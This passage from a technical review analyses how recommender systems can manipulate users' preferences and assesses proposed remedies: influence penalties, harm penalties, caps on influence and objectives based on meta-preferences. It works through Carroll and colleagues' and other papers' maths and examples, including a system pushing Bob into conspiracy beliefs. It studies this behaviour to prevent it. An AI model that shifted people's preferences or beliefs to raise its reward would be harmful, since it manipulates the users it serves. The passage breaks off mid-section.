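To train a policy against both baselines, Carroll and colleagues subtract two penalties from engagement. Let $V_{\text{now}}$ be the total value of a user's picks by her current preferences, which is how they define engagement. Let $V_0$ and $V_{\text{nat}}$ be the value of the same picks by her initial and natural preferences. The two scores are then $V_{\text{now}} - V_0$ and $V_{\text{now}} - V_{\text{nat}}$. With penalty weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, the objective is

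$$V_{\text{now}} - \nu_1(V_{\text{now}} - V_0) - \nu_2(V_{\text{now}} - V_{\text{nat}})$$

$$= (1 - \nu_1 - \nu_2)\,V_{\text{now}} + \nu_1 V_0 + \nu_2 V_{\text{nat}}$$

Dividing by $1 - \nu_1 - \nu_2$ doesn't change which policy is best, as long as that number is positive. The result is a weighted sum of three values:

$$V_{\text{now}} + \nu_1' V_0 + \nu_2' V_{\text{nat}}, \qquad \nu_i' = \frac{\nu_i}{1 - \nu_1 - \nu_2}$$

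Carroll and colleagues weight the three values equally, which corresponds to an original penalty weight of one third for each baseline. The policy therefore scores highest when users pick items that would suit them as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have been with a random feed.

The rescaling works only if the penalty weights total less than 1. At 1, current preferences drop out of the objective. Above 1, the penalty rewards the policy for making users value their own picks less, which is the kind of change it was supposed to prevent. Suppose both baselines are (1, 0), the weights total 1.5 and the gardener picks the gardening item. If her tastes haven't changed, the policy earns 1. If the policy has shifted them to (0.6, 0.8), the item is worth 0.6 to her and $D$ is −0.4, so the policy earns $0.6 + 1.5 \times 0.4 = 1.2$.

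With smaller weights, the penalty works as intended in the ten-video example. Without penalties, the football plan earns 5.6 and the gardening plan 5.0. If both baselines are (1, 0) and the penalties have total weight $\nu$, the football plan earns $5.6(1 - \nu)$, so any total weight above about 0.11 makes gardening the better plan. The required weight rises over a longer horizon, but 0.375 is enough at any length.

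But a large enough gain can still outweigh the penalty for shifting her. If the football videos were twice as strong, (0, 2), each would be worth 1.6 to her after the shift. Under Carroll and colleagues' weights, the policy would keep a third of that, or 0.53, compared with 0.5 for a gardening video. The policy would then score higher by turning her into a football fan in any run of more than 48 videos.

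The training pseudocode in the appendix has a sign error. It adds $D$ to the reward, whereas the text subtracts it. Adding $D$ would reward the policy for causing shifts, and the reported results are consistent with subtracting it.

### Four policies under the true rules

Carroll and colleagues first trained policies directly on their simulated users. They computed the penalties from the true rules of preference change, so that they could test the scores without errors from a learned user model. The policies chose among six slates, each concentrated around a different direction on the circle of tastes. The discount factor was 0 for myopic policies and 0.99 for long-horizon policies.

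The table shows averages over 1,000 simulated histories. The last two columns come from subtracting the second and third values from the first. The published sums differ slightly from the totals of the rounded values.

| Policy | $V_{\text{now}}$ | $V_0$ | $V_{\text{nat}}$ | Sum | $D$ from initial | $D$ from natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
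| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

The unpenalised long-horizon policy earned by far the most engagement. But its users would have been indifferent to what they picked if they had still held their initial preferences, and would have disliked it if they had held their natural preferences. The myopic policy earned less engagement but scored higher on the sum, 9.69 to 6.33.

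With the penalties, long-horizon training raised the sum to 16.05 and brought both scores close to zero. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this engagement "slightly lower", but few platforms would consider the loss slight, since Kuaishou's engineers reported gains of just 0.54 and 1.24 percent in time spent as successes. The size of the loss partly reflects the simulation, which Carroll and colleagues designed so that shifting users' preferences would greatly increase engagement.

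The penalty didn't always reduce engagement. It raised the myopic policy's engagement from 5.71 to 6.20, and the penalised policy shifted users less by both scores. A myopic policy doesn't try to maximise engagement over a whole history, so a different objective can raise that total by accident. Carroll and colleagues call the behaviour of these penalised myopic policies somewhat arbitrary, so the gain may not carry over to other settings.

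### The sum as both target and judge

Carroll and colleagues treat the sum as a better proxy for true value than any of its parts, and they use it to compare the policies. But the penalised long-horizon policy was the only long-horizon policy trained to optimise that sum. Its high score is evidence that the training succeeded, but it doesn't establish whether users are better off.

The comparison between the two unpenalised policies is less circular, because both pursued engagement alone. The sum ranked the long-horizon policy lower, and that policy also concentrated users' preferences more strongly. This gives the measure some support. However, the researchers judged by eye that the stronger concentration looked worse, so the test compares the measure with their own impression of what is undesirable.

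The ranking also depends on how much weight the baselines get. Suppose current preferences have a weight of 1 and each baseline has a weight of $w$. The results in the table then give a different winner for different values of $w$:

| Weight on each baseline, $w$ | Highest-scoring policy |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.16 | Long-horizon, unpenalised |
| About 0.16 to 0.23 | Myopic, penalised |
| Above about 0.23 | Long-horizon, penalised |

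The result in favour of the penalised policy therefore holds without exactly equal weights, but it requires a designer to give considerable weight to preferences that users no longer have, or never had. By the same calculation, the unpenalised myopic policy scores higher than the unpenalised long-horizon one only when $w$ exceeds about 0.34.

A more independent test would judge the policies by a measure that wasn't used to train them. Farquhar and colleagues did this in their ice-cream world, where they didn't use the score that deducted points for pushing the person in training. Here, researchers could penalise shifts from one baseline and evaluate the policy against another, or evaluate it with cosine distance, which would also count shifts that $D$ misses. Carroll and colleagues did plot preferences under the penalised long-horizon policy and found them closer to both baselines. That check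 doesn't depend on the formula for $D$, but it still assumes that it is good for preferences to be near those baselines.

### Scoring with a learned model

A platform doesn't know the true rules, so it would have to estimate the scores with a learned user model, and probably train the policy on simulated users too. Carroll and colleagues tested both steps by comparing true and estimated scores for four long-horizon policies, two trained under the true rules and two trained entirely in the learned model. The $D$ columns are again differences between two reported values.

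| Where the policy trained | Penalised? | True sum | Estimated sum | True $D$ from natural | Estimated $D$ from natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rules | No | 6.33 | 8.91 | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| True rules | Yes | 16.05 | 14.87 | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| Learned model | No | 3.36 | 7.17 | 8.23 | 5.01 |
| Learned model | Yes | 15.52 | 15.15 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

The penalised policy that never encountered a true simulated user reached a true sum of 15.52, only 3 percent below the policy trained under the true rules. It showed little sign of having learned to exploit errors in the measure. But it had few ways to find such errors because it chose from only six slates, whereas a real recommender chooses from millions of items.

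The estimated scores are less reliable for evaluating policies, and the learned model's errors are largest for the policies that a designer would most want to detect. The estimated scores are too favourable for both unpenalised policies, at 8.91 against a true 6.33 and 7.17 against a true 3.36. For the policy trained under the true rules, the estimated $D$ from natural preferences is less than half the true figure.

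Most of this error comes from estimating the value of users' picks by their natural preferences, which the model overestimates by more than 3 for each unpenalised policy. To estimate that value, the model must infer users' initial preferences from a history that the policy has shaped, then predict how those preferences would have developed naturally. If the inferred initial preferences are too close to the ones users had under the policy, the policy will appear to have shifted them less than it did. The reported results don't show whether this happened.

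The estimates correctly order penalised and unpenalised training, where the gap is large, but they reverse the order of the two penalised policies, putting the one trained in the learned model first. Carroll and colleagues' statement that the estimates preserve the relative order of the policies is therefore only partly true. The reported standard errors, all below 0.1 for the true scores, cover chance differences between simulated users, so they don't measure how much the order would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

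The paper gives no estimated scores for the myopic policies, although a company deciding whether to move from myopic to long-horizon training would most need to compare those scores with the long-horizon ones. The true gap between the two unpenalised policies was 3.36, and the estimates for the unpenalised long-horizon policies were too high by 2.58 and 3.81. Errors of that size could hide most or all of the gap.

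### Whether a random feed is neutral

Natural preference shifts are a useful baseline only if a random feed fairly represents having no recommender. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a random feed moves most users from near 130 degrees on the circle of tastes towards 80 degrees. If a policy instead kept a user at 130 degrees and showed her items that matched her tastes perfectly, each item would have a value of 1 under those tastes but only 0.64 under tastes at 80 degrees. The policy would therefore add 0.36 to $D$ at every step without changing her tastes.

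Carroll and colleagues point out that moving users to 270 degrees, where engagement is highest, isn't necessarily desirable, since engagement isn't the same as value. Moving them to 80 degrees isn't necessarily desirable either. A random feed wasn't neutral in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, because it polarised readers.

On a real platform, the effect of a random feed would depend on the catalogue. If three quarters of the videos were about football, about three quarters of a random feed would be too. Creators also tend to make what the existing recommender promotes, so a random draw from their videos can retain some of its influence. The designer could draw topics at random instead of videos, but someone would then have to decide what counts as a topic.

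Other users complicate the baseline further. In the model that Mollabagher and Naghizadeh use, a person's opinion depends partly on the opinions of friends, so someone who ignores every recommendation is still influenced by friends who follow theirs. Giving the gardener a random feed while her friends keep their usual ones would therefore not show how she would develop without the recommender. To show that, the platform would have to simulate random feeds for everyone and how users influence one another.

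### The pull towards the baseline

Carroll and colleagues warn that focusing only on departures from initial preferences would produce a system that tries to keep people the same. They add the natural baseline and the engagement term partly to guard against this. The combination weakens the incentive to preserve initial preferences, but the policy still receives more reward when users have some preferences rather than others.

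To see why, suppose the gardener's preferences began at (1, 0), and with a random feed her daughter's football team would have moved them to (0.8, 0.6). Suppose also that the catalogue has a video represented by a vector of length 1 for every mixture of gardening and football. If her current preferences are $u$ and the weights are equal, the highest total the policy can earn from one video is the length of $u + (1, 0) + (0.8, 0.6)$.

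| Her current preferences | Highest total per video |
|---|---|
| (1, 0), as she began | 2.86 |
| (0.95, 0.32), halfway between the baselines | 2.90 |
| (0.8, 0.6), her natural preferences | 2.86 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2.78 |
| (0, 1) | 2.41 |

With engagement alone, every row would score 1, so the reward would not favour any of these tastes. With the penalties, the reward is highest when her preferences are halfway between the two baselines. If the baselines coincide, it is highest when her preferences stay there. The differences are small in this example, but for a long-horizon policy they add up over every later video.

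The path-specific objective scores items by how the user's preferences would develop under the default, so the policy cannot raise its score by changing her actual preferences in any direction. By contrast, Carroll and colleagues' objective includes her current preferences, so the policy can raise the total by bringing them closer to the other two sets. This gives it an incentive to preserve preferences, which Krueger and colleagues distinguished from having no incentive to change them.

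Under the penalised long-horizon policy, users' picks were worth 6.21 by their initial preferences but only 5.28 by their current ones. On average, then, the policy served users' earlier tastes better than their present ones. A user whose tastes had changed for good reasons could find such a feed stale, yet its negative $D$ would count in its favour.

### Penalising harmful choices

A designer can avoid choosing a baseline by penalising a specific outcome. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) assume that a platform knows which items are harmful and never recommends them. At each step, a user either picks a recommended item or rejects them all and chooses from everything that exists, including harmful items.

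If $p$ is the probability of a pick from the slate and $h$ is the harmful share of choices made elsewhere, the probability of harm is $(1 - p)h$. The designer maximises clicks minus a penalty on harm with weight $\lambda$:

$$p - \lambda(1 - p)h = (1 + \lambda h)\,p - \lambda h$$

If preferences never change, $h$ is fixed and the right-hand side rises with $p$ for every $\lambda$, so the best policy is the one that gets the most clicks, however heavy the penalty. Chee and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A platform that models its users as unaffected by recommendations could therefore add a harm penalty to its objective and get exactly the same recommendations as before.

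The penalty starts to matter once preferences can move. In Chee and colleagues' model, each choice pulls the user's profile towards the chosen item, while an inherent taste $u_0$ pulls it back:

$$u_{t+1} = \mathbb{E}\left[\beta u_0 + \alpha v_t + (1 - \alpha - \beta)u_t\right]$$

Here $v_t$ is the chosen item. With Chee and colleagues' main settings for harmless items, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.15$, one football video would move the gardener from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). If she kept picking football, her preferences would settle at about (0.23, 0.77). Chee and colleagues judge a policy by its clicks and harm once preferences have settled.

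They also show that a natural method for finding the best policy can give results arbitrarily far from the best. This method alternates between choosing the best recommendations for the current profile and calculating where those recommendations would take the profile. The first step holds the profile fixed, which makes the harm penalty drop out, so $\lambda$ never affects the outcome. Their own method instead calculates how the settled profile would respond to a small change in the policy, then adjusts the policy in the direction that improves the objective.

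They tested it on profiles of 100 users and 100 films in each of five genres, derived from real ratings. A film counted as harmful if a parental guide rated it "Severe" in any category, such as violence or profanity. These are the results for action films with $\lambda$ set to 100. The last column is approximate because it is the average harm divided by the average share of rejected slates.

| Policy | Picks from the slate | Harmful choices | Harmful share of choices made elsewhere |
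|---|---|---|---|
| Chee and colleagues' method | 0.810 | 0.055 | 0.29 |
| Alternating steps | 0.774 | 0.070 | 0.31 |
| Best if preferences were fixed | 0.778 | 0.071 | 0.32 |
| Random | 0.487 | 0.162 | 0.32 |

Their method achieved the best combined objective in every genre. The paper also says that the method got more clicks and caused less harm than its competitors in every genre, but in its own results for fantasy films, the alternating method got more clicks (0.662 to 0.649) and caused the same harm to three decimal places.

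The last column shows that the new method makes users' choices elsewhere slightly less harmful, but reduces harm mostly by keeping users picking from the slate. It does this partly by recommending films that they become more likely to pick as their preferences settle. This is an induced shift towards what the platform serves, which $D$ would count against the policy. A harm penalty can therefore create a new incentive for a recommender to change its users, and it doesn't limit changes between harmless tastes such as gardening and football.

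Random recommendations led to the most harm in all five genres, mainly because users rejected their slates and went elsewhere. The harmful share of the choices made elsewhere was about the same as under the fixed-preference policy, so the result is weaker evidence against a random feed as a safe baseline than it first appears. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users had to pick something from every slate, so their natural baseline leaves out the effect of users going elsewhere. Real people might spend little time on a random feed, and their tastes would then depend on whatever they did instead.

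The film and user profiles come from real data, but these results depend on assumed rules for how preferences change. The model also assumes that the platform knows every harmful item. This assumption is harder to meet for political content, where people disagree about what is harmful, or when the harm comes from the shift in preferences itself rather than from any single video.

### Recommenders that follow drift and users who resist it

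Some recent methods with "drift" in their titles are designed instead to keep up with changing preferences. In one test of *PEARL* (2026), the tastes of three quarters of users gradually reverse over three rounds of training. By the tenth round, PEARL earns 3.6 points more reward than a greedy recommender because it explores more while tastes are changing. The tastes follow a fixed schedule that the recommendations can't affect, so this experiment can't show whether the method would cause drift.

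*MEMOIR* (2026) goes further and extrapolates each user's changes. One of its training terms assumes that successive changes point in the same direction, as when someone moves gradually from casual to formal clothes. This could help serve people whose tastes are changing on their own. But if the recommender caused the first change, the same assumption would lead it to predict more of that change and recommend items to match.

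Users might also limit drift themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a person whose next opinion depends on their initial opinion, their current one and the recommendation. If the initial opinion has a weight of 0.4 and the current one 0.2, someone who always clicks ends up halfway between their initial opinion and the recommendation. Someone who clicks less as their opinion drifts can keep the drift below a chosen limit.

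In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, such a user divides their probability of clicking by a fixed number whenever their opinion is more than a set amount away from where it started. If the recommendations and their friends' opinions are far enough from the user's original view, that probability eventually falls to zero. The platform earns reward only from clicks, so these users themselves penalise a feed that shifts their opinions. This doesn't require the platform to measure anyone's preferences, but users have to know exactly what they originally thought and notice each departure from it, which is difficult if opinions change slowly.

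### Caps on influence

Designers could also set a limit on influence instead of a price. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose this for AI systems in general, including recommenders, though they report no experiments. They compare a person's expected preferences under a policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

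Here $\theta_t$ represents the person's preferences and $d$ is a distance chosen by the designer. A policy is acceptable only if $\Delta_t$ never exceeds a maximum $\delta_{\max}$ and its sum over time stays within a budget $B$. Because $d$ is a real distance, it would count the gardener's loss of interest in cooking even if the feed never showed her a cooking video. Unlike with a penalty, no amount of extra engagement would make a forbidden shift worthwhile.

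Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on the speed of change, but $\Delta_t$ is the whole gap between the two courses at step $t$. A policy that opens a gap of 0.4 overnight faces the same limit as one that takes a year to do so. Limiting speed would require a bound on how much the gap grows from one step to the next. Oddly, a gap of 0.04 that lasts 100 steps also uses as much of the budget as a gap of 0.4 that lasts ten.

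The formula also averages preferences before comparing them, so opposite shifts can cancel out. On an opinion scale from −1 to 1, a policy that is equally likely to push someone to −0.5 or 0.5 gives an average of 0. If the baseline is also 0, the measured gap is zero, even though the policy always moves the person. Averaging the distances from the baseline would avoid this.

When preferences can't be observed, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the choices people make in one fixed situation. A platform could occasionally show everyone the same slate, with one gardening video and one football video. The gardener's shift towards football would show up as a higher probability of picking the football video. Using the same slate removes the effect of differences between feeds, but a user who chose more carelessly could still look like one whose tastes had changed.

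Caps, like penalties, need a baseline, and Kanwal and Tran argue that the right one depends on the setting. For a teaching system, they suggest comparing a student's development with what would happen under a human tutor. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people are already on a harmful course, as in addiction. If a gambler would bet more every month without the system, a feed that helped them stop would move them far from that baseline and could exceed its influence budget.

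## Whose preferences decide whether a shift is harmful

If a feed helps a gambler stop betting, whether it has harmed him depends on which of his preferences count. He would have objected when he wanted to bet more every month, but may be grateful now that he has stopped. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine this choice for AI systems in general. They assume that the designer already knows every set of preferences a person could come to have and how the system's actions change them. The designer therefore doesn't have to estimate either, but a person's past, present and future preferences can still conflict.

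### Rewards that change with the person

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues allow several in what they call a *dynamic reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP), which has five parts:

- $S$, the possible states of the outside world, such as the history of slates and clicks
- $\Theta$, the person's possible *cognitive states*
- $A$, the actions the system can take
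- $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$, the probability that action $a$ leads to the outside state $s'$ and the cognitive state $\theta'$
- $R_\theta$, a reward function for each cognitive state $\theta$

A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how a person rates an action, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The definition is broad because methods that learn rewards from human feedback can't reliably separate these causes. For example, someone who has just eaten and someone who has lost interest in cooking may both skip a recipe video. The designer still has to decide which changes in $\theta$ matter.

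Each reward function can rate any action, even one that the system takes while the person is in a different cognitive state. People can therefore object today to what a system would show them after changing their minds. Let $r_t$ be the rating that $R_\theta$ gives to what happens at step $t$. By the preferences in state $\theta$, a policy $\pi$ that runs for $H$ steps is worth the total of these ratings, averaged over chance:

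$$EU_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{H-1}\right]$$

A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy has the highest worth according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. His two reward functions are:

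| | Show conspiracies | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob's original preferences** | −100 | 10 |
| **Bob's preferences as a conspiracy theorist** | 100 | −100 |

It is unclear what the system should do in this example, because the user's original and later preferences conflict. The system should never show him conspiracy theories if it follows his original preferences, even if he has come to believe them, but should always show them if it follows his later preferences, even if he has stopped believing them.

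Using a long-horizon recommender in effect means choosing between these views, because the recommender counts each click as the user gives it at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this objective *real-time reward*. The first push has a reward of −100 and each later one has a reward of 100, so pushing at all $H$ steps yields $100(H-1) - 100$, compared with $10H$ for doing nothing. Over two steps, doing nothing yields 20 and pushing yields 0. Over three, pushing yields 100 and doing nothing yields 30, and the difference grows by 90 with every further step. Real-time reward therefore favours the push at any horizon above 2. A table in the paper's appendix lists the push as optimal at every horizon, which is inconsistent with these rewards.

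One could defend real-time reward by saying that Bob gains more than he loses if the numbers are right, but only by assuming that a rating of 100 from one version of Bob can make up for a rating of −100 from another. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person rates doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0 and, once influenced, rates them at 25 and 20. Both sets of preferences favour doing nothing, so there is no ambiguity about which is better. Real-time reward still favours influence at every step except the last, because influence keeps the person in the state where they rate everything higher. A feed would have the same incentive if it could make users click more on everything.

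### Judging by initial preferences

The *initial reward* objective values every step by the preferences a person had at the start. If Bob starts with his original preferences, the system has no reason to change them and leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it receives 100 for each push and −100 for each step without one. If he later changed his mind by chance, the system would still receive 100 for pushing him back, although he would now rate the push at −100.

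Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning Bob's preferences periodically may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will still want conspiracies. Mixing in other preferences may not help either. The training penalty from Carroll's 2022 paper gives equal weight to current, initial and natural preferences. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, his current and initial preferences together outweigh his natural ones, and the best policy is still to keep pushing him toward conspiracies. A platform that first records the gardener's tastes after her shift to football would lock in football in the same way.

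Society also changes while the recorded preferences stay fixed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that systems strongly aligned with users' past preferences become increasingly misaligned with their environment.

Initial reward can even favour changing the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. The best policy according to that ambition is to push him into writing and keep him there. Once he is a poet he hates it, and each further step is worth −10 by his new preferences.

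### Identical numbers and opposite judgments

Most people would probably side with the original Bob, but we can't tell why from the rewards. Carroll and colleagues use the same rewards in an example about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she rates at −100 while tired and 100 once she has energy. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana, though doing so against her wishes could be paternalistic.

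If it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to push Bob, no formula that uses only states, actions and rewards can give the correct answer for both. All the influence measures described so far (a distance between preferences, the score $D$, and a comparison with a system that can't change its users) would give Bob and Diana the same result. To tell the cases apart, a designer needs other information, such as what the content is, how it changes people, or what they think of the change.

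### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose preferences determine the reward at each step.

| Objective | Preferences behind each step's reward | Influence it encourages | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Shifts that raise later ratings | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist over three or more steps |
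| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Any shift that makes the person approve of what happened | Ignores earlier objections and pushes Bob even over one step |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Keeping the person the same, or any change the initial preferences call for | Locks in Bob's beliefs if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, and makes Derek unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Whatever those preferences favour | Makes Derek unhappy, and can't aim for anything better than natural development |
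| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but preferences must develop exactly as they would without the system | None | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, for one step at a time | Shifts that come with an immediate reward | Serves clickbait and loses the benefits of planning |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Whatever that set favours | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it can move the person away from it |
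| ParetoUD | Every set the person could reach | Only influence that no set rates as worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues place both the 2022 penalty and the path-specific objective under natural shifts reward. Derek's case shows how such an objective can still lead to influence. Without the system, he would keep his ambition to be a poet but never act on it. His natural preferences therefore favour poetry, so the system makes him a poet. It has no incentive to change his preferences for their own sake, but they change as a side effect of that career.

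Farquhar and colleagues accept such side effects where they expect no harm from them. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes preferences develop differently than they would under inaction. They chose this definition because many real settings don't seem stable enough for side effects to be safe.

### Changing the horizon

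A longer horizon can make influence more or less likely, according to Carroll and colleagues, although the myopic row might suggest that the remedy is to find the right horizon. A longer horizon encourages influence by making room for influence that takes many steps and by giving the benefits of influence more time to outweigh its drawbacks. It also discourages influence by taking into account long-term drawbacks that a shorter horizon misses.

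They prove a general result about the second effect for real-time reward. It covers finite worlds without chance events, in which a person has two possible reward functions and one action changes the first into the second for good. Let $\bar r_1$ be the best average reward per step if the change never happens, and $\bar r_2$ an average that the system can earn after it. If $\bar r_2$ is higher, then beyond some horizon every optimal policy makes the change. Bringing it about costs a fixed amount $C$, and the gain is roughly

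$$H(\bar r_2 - \bar r_1) - C$$

This is positive once $H$ is large enough, however large $C$ is. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case because he can change back, but the arithmetic is similar, with 100 per step after the change and 10 without it.

Clickbait shows the opposite pattern. It brings more reward immediately but then makes users distrust the feed, so a horizon of one step favours it and longer ones don't. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Influence can also be the better policy only at intermediate horizons. In one of the appendix examples, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step, while influence gives −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence gives more total reward only at horizons from 6 to 15. If a feed offers many kinds of influence, every horizon may favour at least one of them.

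It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Suppose a feed always shows the video it predicts will lead to the longest session, then retrains the predictor on the results. It looks only one choice ahead, but the sessions it learns from include its own later choices, so each round improves whole sequences of videos. Carroll and colleagues argue that with accurate predictions and a stable environment, this loop would converge on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. They acknowledge that real platforms are unlikely to meet either condition fully. Still, such a recommender's horizon depends on the metric it predicts, so a designer could be wrong to call it myopic.

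### The price of caution

Two of the eight objectives avoid harmful influence by restricting the policy. Constrained real-time reward forbids any departure from natural development. *ParetoUD*, which Carroll and colleagues also propose, allows influence if it is *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that every reachable set of preferences rates the policy at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

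Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD keeps those that no other passing policy can improve on for one set of preferences without doing worse for another. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would rank staying undecided last, so the system may encourage either career.

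Bob's preferences have no such common ground, so under ParetoUD the system takes no action. Kanwal and Tran object that the criterion would often recommend inaction in practice, and Carroll and colleagues agree that this is its main weakness. But Kanwal and Tran overstate the problem when they claim that inaction always satisfies the criterion. Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, but in Taylor's case it fails the second requirement.

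The criterion is strict partly because it includes the preferences of every reachable cognitive state, meaning any state that some policy could bring about. A course on checking sources might suit the original Bob perfectly, but it would be ruled out if the conspiracy theorist he could become rated it as worse than nothing. A system with more power to change people can create more such objectors, so it has fewer permissible actions, even if it would never use that power.

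A recommender's designer must also decide what counts as inaction, since a feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a feed based on users' votes would probably show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

They judged the eight objectives on Bob, Derek and the clickbait feed. Privileged reward depends on which preferences the designer picks. Of the other seven, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD never produced a policy they considered undesirable, and both chose inaction in all three cases. From this they conclude that every objective either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. The verdicts are their own moral judgments, as they acknowledge, so the comparison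 already relies on someone's judgment from outside the mathematics.

### Users' preferences about their own preferences

The user is one possible judge of whether a shift is harmful. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that causal analysis can't separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. They criticise the random-slate baseline because it counts both against a policy.

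A *meta-preference* is a preference about a preference. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure, while someone who is glad to enjoy it has what Ashton and Franklin call a righteous pleasure. People also have wishes about their future tastes. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. A recommender could wrong him by changing his tastes against such wishes, or by keeping him in a taste he wants to lose. People may also care how their preferences change. They may accept a change that comes from their own reading but resent the same change if a system worked to produce it.

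Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask for consent before showing it. Film classification is a partial precedent, although it warns viewers about a film's content rather than its effects on them. The recommender could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that someone could reject, for example, a supposed taste for 1970s musicals. Asking for consent still requires a user model that can predict shifts, so it supplements the earlier measures by letting users judge the predicted shifts themselves.

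A recommender could get round this by first changing the user's meta-preferences and then changing their preferences with their consent. Ashton and Franklin raise this objection themselves. Their best reply is that meta-preferences are more stable. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change that wish too. They leave open how easily a recommender could change such a wish.

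Bob's case makes the reply look weaker, because his wishes about what the system should show him reverse along with his beliefs. Recording his wishes before any exposure would prevent that but bring back lock-in. Carroll and colleagues consider explicit meta-preferences a useful extension of their framework. With this extension, reward functions would rate changes from one reward function to another, but someone would still have to decide whose ratings count.

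Platforms also have a commercial reason not to ask users what they prefer. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), by Ashton, Franklin and two colleagues, reports that platforms have widely dropped systems that use stated preferences such as ratings, because these systems predict behaviour less well. That is a good reason to leave ratings out of a click predictor but not out of an influence measure, where a person's answer matters most when it differs from their clicks. Later studies of real users collected such answers through surveys on a live feed.

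### Reflective and habitual choice

Another approach is to judge a shift by what people want on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability $q$. While it is interested, each item is worth $\bar v$ on average, minus the value $W$ of spending the time elsewhere. Once it loses interest, each further item only costs $W$. The user may still be unable to stop, because after each item the impulsive self carries on automatically with probability $p$, which Kleinberg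 and colleagues call the content's *moreishness*. For a user who visits at all, the expected session length $L$ and the reflective self's expected net value $V$ are

$$L = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad V = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

With $\bar v = 1.5$ and $W = 1$, a platform can lengthen sessions from 10 items to 14 in two very different ways:

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net value to the reflective self |
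|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |

Average session length can't distinguish the last two rows. If the platform keeps raising moreishness, sessions approach 15 items as the net value falls to zero. Beyond that point, the reflective self stops opening the app and engagement drops abruptly to zero.

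These preferences never change, so the model doesn't measure preference shifts, but it suggests a way to judge them. A feed that gives the gardener a lasting interest in football raises $\bar v$ or $q$, while one that only makes it harder for her to stop watching raises $p$. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against treating every appeal to impulse as harmful, because content that is harder to stop watching may also be more valuable. If raising $p$ from 0 to 0.5 also raised $\bar v$ from 1.5 to 1.7, the net value would rise from 5 to 6.

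Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, build a similar division into simulated users who learn over time. Each user values an action by a weighted average of two estimates, one from habit and one from planning:

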